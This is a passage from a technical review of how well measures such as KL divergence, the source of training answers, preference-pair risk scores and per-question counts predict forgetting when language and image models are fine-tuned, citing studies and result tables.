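Developers can roughly estimate how much a model will forget, but they can't reliably predict which abilities it will lose. The best-tested predictor is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. It tracked forgetting closely within one small experiment but only moderately across tasks. Because it is a single total, it doesn't show where in an output the model changed, and step weights help determine where those changes occur.

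### Drift on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) set out to explain why reinforcement learning tends to damage old abilities less than SFT does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, they used either SFT or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Across dozens of runs with different settings, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than SFT models with the same score on the new task.

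The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method produced it. The best was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]\Big]$$

where the average runs over prompts $x$ from the new task. This reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty. It is large when the fine-tuned model has become unlikely to give answers that the original model often gave. Computing it takes no data from the old tasks, so a developer can follow it during training.

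To test many candidates cheaply, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. They fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes, collecting about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained ($R^2$), using a curve with a squared term:

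| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL, opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Parameter change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Parameter change, unweighted | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues computed Fisher information on inputs from the old task, but it still predicted forgetting much worse than KL did. In their language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

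They also tested the idea by changing the SFT targets. If KL governs forgetting, SFT should cause the least forgetting when its targets are as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Such targets keep the relative probabilities of the correct digits and drop the incorrect ones. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.6 to odd digits. The targets are then "4" three quarters of the time and "8" one quarter of the time. SFT on these targets caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. The answers a model learns to give therefore seem to affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

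On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a preference method, SimPO, which is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Trained on correct and incorrect answers written by other models, it forgot about as much as SFT. A simple reinforcement learning method that used only the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own text rather than from learning from incorrect answers. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test DPO, but it may carry the same risk as SimPO when the pairs are written by other models.

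An $R^2$ of 0.96 measures how well a curve fits finished runs, not how accurately forgetting can be forecast for a new model or task. Such a forecast would require knowing the right curve in advance.

### A weaker relation across tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) checked the same measure on language models in *Retaining by Doing*. Their tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a larger model, and with "self-SFT" on correct answers the model itself had written before training. They measured forgetting as the average drop on tasks the model hadn't trained on, including a maths benchmark and two safety benchmarks.

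They too found that GRPO forgot little. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on general knowledge, SFT improved that score by 11.1 points and cost 38.5 points elsewhere, while GRPO improved it by 14.6 and cost nothing. But the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight line with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, although this isn't strictly comparable with the curves that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted. The figures for their two smallest models show where the relation breaks down:

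| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: points lost | SFT: KL | SFT: points lost | GRPO: KL | GRPO: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
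| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL is even less reliable for predicting forgetting across rows. Llama had a KL of 70.6 under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 under self-SFT on general knowledge and lost 14 points.

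Part of the problem is probably scale, since the KL of a whole answer is summed over its tokens and can be much larger on tasks with long answers. But taking logarithms of the KL values in the table raises the correlation only to about 0.62, so scale doesn't explain everything. The studies also differ in design. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings many times on the same task, whereas Chen and colleagues pooled different tasks and models and estimated each KL from 100 examples. KL may rank runs of one kind well but still predict forgetting poorly for a new kind of training.

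Both groups agree that forgetting depends on who wrote the training answers, which a developer can know before training. Chen and colleagues found that using answers written by the starting model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. But when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data, even SFT caused little or no forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually didn't increase forgetting.

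### What a single total leaves out

The KL of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y_{<k} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big]\Big]$$

Two training runs can have the same total but distribute it differently across tokens. Suppose the total is 2 in both. In one run, all of it falls on the first token, which is enough to cut the chance of opening with a refusal from 99% to about 12.5%. In the other, it is spread evenly over 100 tokens, and each term of 0.02 is enough to shift an even choice between two words to 60 to 40. The first model has largely stopped refusing, while the second may only phrase things a little differently.

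The problem is worse in image generators, because the usual penalty gives the same velocity drift 81 times less weight at *s* = 0.9 than at *s* = 0.1. A model could change its layouts considerably and add little to the total, which mostly reflects changes in detail.

The small digit network gives one label per picture, so it has no sequence of steps over which drift could be spread. The closest fit therefore comes from a setting where drift can't fall on different steps. The weaker fit in language models may partly reflect differences in which steps the drift fell on, but nobody can tell that from the total drift.

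A useful per-step measure would have to predict forgetting better than total KL alone. To test one, researchers could train a model on the same data with several step weightings, then compare runs with equal total KL and equal scores on the new task. The drift at particular tokens or noise levels should predict which ability each run lost, including for runs not used to fit the prediction.

The closest measurement by Shenfeld and colleagues is per training update. In the small network, updates that changed KL more on the digits also pointed more nearly in the direction that raised the loss on clothes. This helps show when in training the damage happens, but not where in an output. Qi and colleagues measured the change in KL at each token of harmful answers, and Park and Park measured change at each noise level, but neither tested whether the location of the change predicts a drop in other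 abilities.

### Risky preference pairs

Kim and colleagues looked for warning signs in the preference data, before any training. In August 2026 they proposed a method called BALIGN, which gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The most informative is the reference margin:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

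The first part measures how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer, per token. A large margin in either direction counts as risky, and for Llama, positive margins are weighted three times as heavily as negative ones. The second part is the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers. The third is how much vocabulary the prompt and preferred answer share with examples of general abilities.

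To check each part, the researchers sorted a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences into five equal-sized groups and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each group. They measured forgetting as the drop, in points, in the average score on five general benchmarks. They measured the gain as the rise, also in points, in the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

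| Risk group | Margin: forgetting | Margin: gain | Length: forgetting | Length: gain | Vocabulary: forgetting | Vocabulary: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

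The pairs with the most extreme margins caused by far the most forgetting, and the model learned the least from them. DPO doesn't reduce their weight at first, because its weighting factor starts at the same value for every pair, whether or not the model already ranks the two answers correctly.

The effect of answer length is closely related to step weighting. DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a long answer can dominate the comparison. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the gap between the two log-ratios grows by 2. The loss then falls, although the model has learned nothing about what made one answer better. Kim and colleagues remove such pairs. Dividing each answer's sum by its length would address the same problem by changing the token weights.

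Shared vocabulary didn't predict forgetting, despite the argument that it should make gradients overlap. It did predict how much the model learned, so it was kept in the score.

They then trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The fair comparison is training on a random 5%, because training on fewer pairs reduces forgetting by itself.

| Model and preferences | Forgetting, all pairs | Forgetting, random 5% | Forgetting, selected 5% | Gain, all pairs | Gain, random 5% | Gain, selected 5% |
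|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using fewer pairs. Choosing which pairs to use reduced forgetting by a further 0.15 to 1.23 points, but its clearer benefit was that the models learned more from the same amount of data. The score ranks pairs by risk but doesn't predict how many points a model will lose. Kim and colleagues tuned the score's settings separately for each model on held-out questions from the benchmarks.

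It also doesn't predict which ability will decline. After training on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama scored 9.9 points lower on following instructions and 8.6 lower on school maths. Qwen, trained on the same pairs, scored 6.0 points lower on following instructions and 4.9 lower on coding, but only 0.2 lower on maths.

### Counting lost answers one by one

Average scores can hide forgetting altogether. If a model forgets the answers to 12% of the questions on a test and learns the answers to a different 12%, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked individual questions, counting those a model answered correctly only before training and those it answered correctly only after.

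On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model which doesn't know an answer guesses evenly among the *k* options, independently each time. With accuracy $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the share of questions lost by chance is

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, the 30% it got wrong the first time imply that about another 10% were lucky guesses. Of these guesses, 30% would be wrong the second time, or 3% of all questions. Subtracting that from the 12% of questions observed to go from right to wrong leaves a real loss of 9%.

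They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the smaller models, with losses and gains as corrected percentages of all questions, averaged over the kinds of ability tested:

| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
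| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, from a chat model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

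Instruction tuning looks beneficial on average, but it made Llama lose about one answer in nine. The stage of training alone is a poor predictor of forgetting. In the group that Harmon and colleagues classify as chat models with extensive reasoning training, losses ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2, which barely changed, to 28.8% for OpenMath2, a maths model. They found no single factor that explained the range, though training on a broad mix of subjects appeared to reduce the losses.

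The kind of question predicted forgetting somewhat better. Instruction tuning made Llama forget 25.3% of the questions in a group labelled culture and 20.6% in one labelled knowledge, compared with 5.9% in science and technology. Losses in these two groups also stood out in the Qwen models. But the labels describe the tests poorly. The culture group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes counting objects.

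Larger models usually forgot less. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen lost 8.5% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter one lost 6.7%. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that among models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, size made no difference to the trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping old abilities. Their comparison accounts for how much each model learned, so it is the better test of whether size itself protects against forgetting.

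Many of the lost answers may still be in the weights. Some of the code models replied with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues warn that their count can include answers the model knows but no longer gives in the expected form. Their map also records what happened rather than predicting the outcome for each question. Because developers usually combine SFT and preference training in instruction tuning, the map can't show which of the two caused a loss.

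### Image models after five pictures

Even a tiny amount of training can have wide effects on an image generator. In *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) taught a model one new subject at a time, such as a particular dog or lamp, from five pictures. They then used the model as a classifier, as Jeong and colleagues did, to see what else had changed. Their main method, DreamBooth, already mixes in other pictures of the same type to limit forgetting.

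They also tried a small change to it, called drift correction. On those extra pictures, ordinary DreamBooth trains the model to estimate the noise that was actually added. Drift correction adds a penalty for departing from the original model's estimate of that noise. The table gives average accuracy over ten customised models, and the largest drop for any single class in points:

| Test pictures | Original model | DreamBooth | With drift correction | Worst class, DreamBooth | Worst class, with correction |
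|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 75.9% | 81.0% | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| Pets | 86.9% | 82.6% | 86.6% | 36.4 | 17.1 |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Aircraft | 23.4% | 19.4% | 21.4% | 58.0 | 48.0 |

The corrected models reproduced the new subjects just as well, so learning less doesn't explain why they forgot less. Keeping the models close to their earlier outputs on a narrow set of pictures protected abilities well outside that set, which fits the account Shenfeld and colleagues give for language models.

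When Laria and colleagues trained on pictures of new subjects, the number of pictures was clearly a poor predictor of the damage. Relatedness was a better one, since concepts close to the new subject drifted more than distant ones, though distant ones also changed. Average accuracy was of little use in predicting how badly the worst class would do. The training did not use preferences, so the amounts may not carry over to preference fine-tuning.

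The order in which a model learns subjects affects how much it forgets of each. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) describes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion learned five subjects in turn, starting with a dog, while also training on stored, compressed versions of earlier pictures. After the fifth subject, its pictures of the dog still scored 77.59% for similarity to the originals, 14% higher than with the baseline methods. Reversing the order gave much the same pattern, so forgetting depended mainly on a subject's place in the sequence rather than on what the subject was. Replaying stored examples at random also worked better than choosing the ones most similar to the current training pictures. Relatedness may therefore help predict which concepts will drift without being a good way to choose what to replay.

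### What each predictor can forecast

These predictors differ in what they predict. The table grades them by what the experiments support. It also includes the gradient inner products described earlier, which compare the update with the gradient of a question the model should still be able to answer.

| Predictor | When it is available | Amount of forgetting | Kind of ability | Individual items |
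|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the new task | During training | Good within one task, moderate across tasks | No | No |
| Who wrote the training answers | Before training | Rough | No | No |
| Risk score for preference pairs | Before training | Ranks the data, not the points lost | No | No |
| Losses in similar models | Before training | Weak | Rough | No |
| Relatedness to the new pictures | Before training | Weak | Rough | No |
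| Gradient inner products | Before training, given old questions | Unreliable over long runs | Possible | Often good, with exceptions |

Only the inner products have identified individual answers at risk, and calculating them requires the questions that a developer wants to protect. Confident conflicts identify tokens that are likely to do damage, but they don't show which abilities will get worse.

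KL is the most practical of these measures for a developer who often trains the same model on similar data, because a few finished runs would show how forgetting varies with KL. The developer could then stop training when the predicted forgetting became too large. They would still have to test maths, coding and refusals separately, because the same KL can occur with different amounts of forgetting in each.
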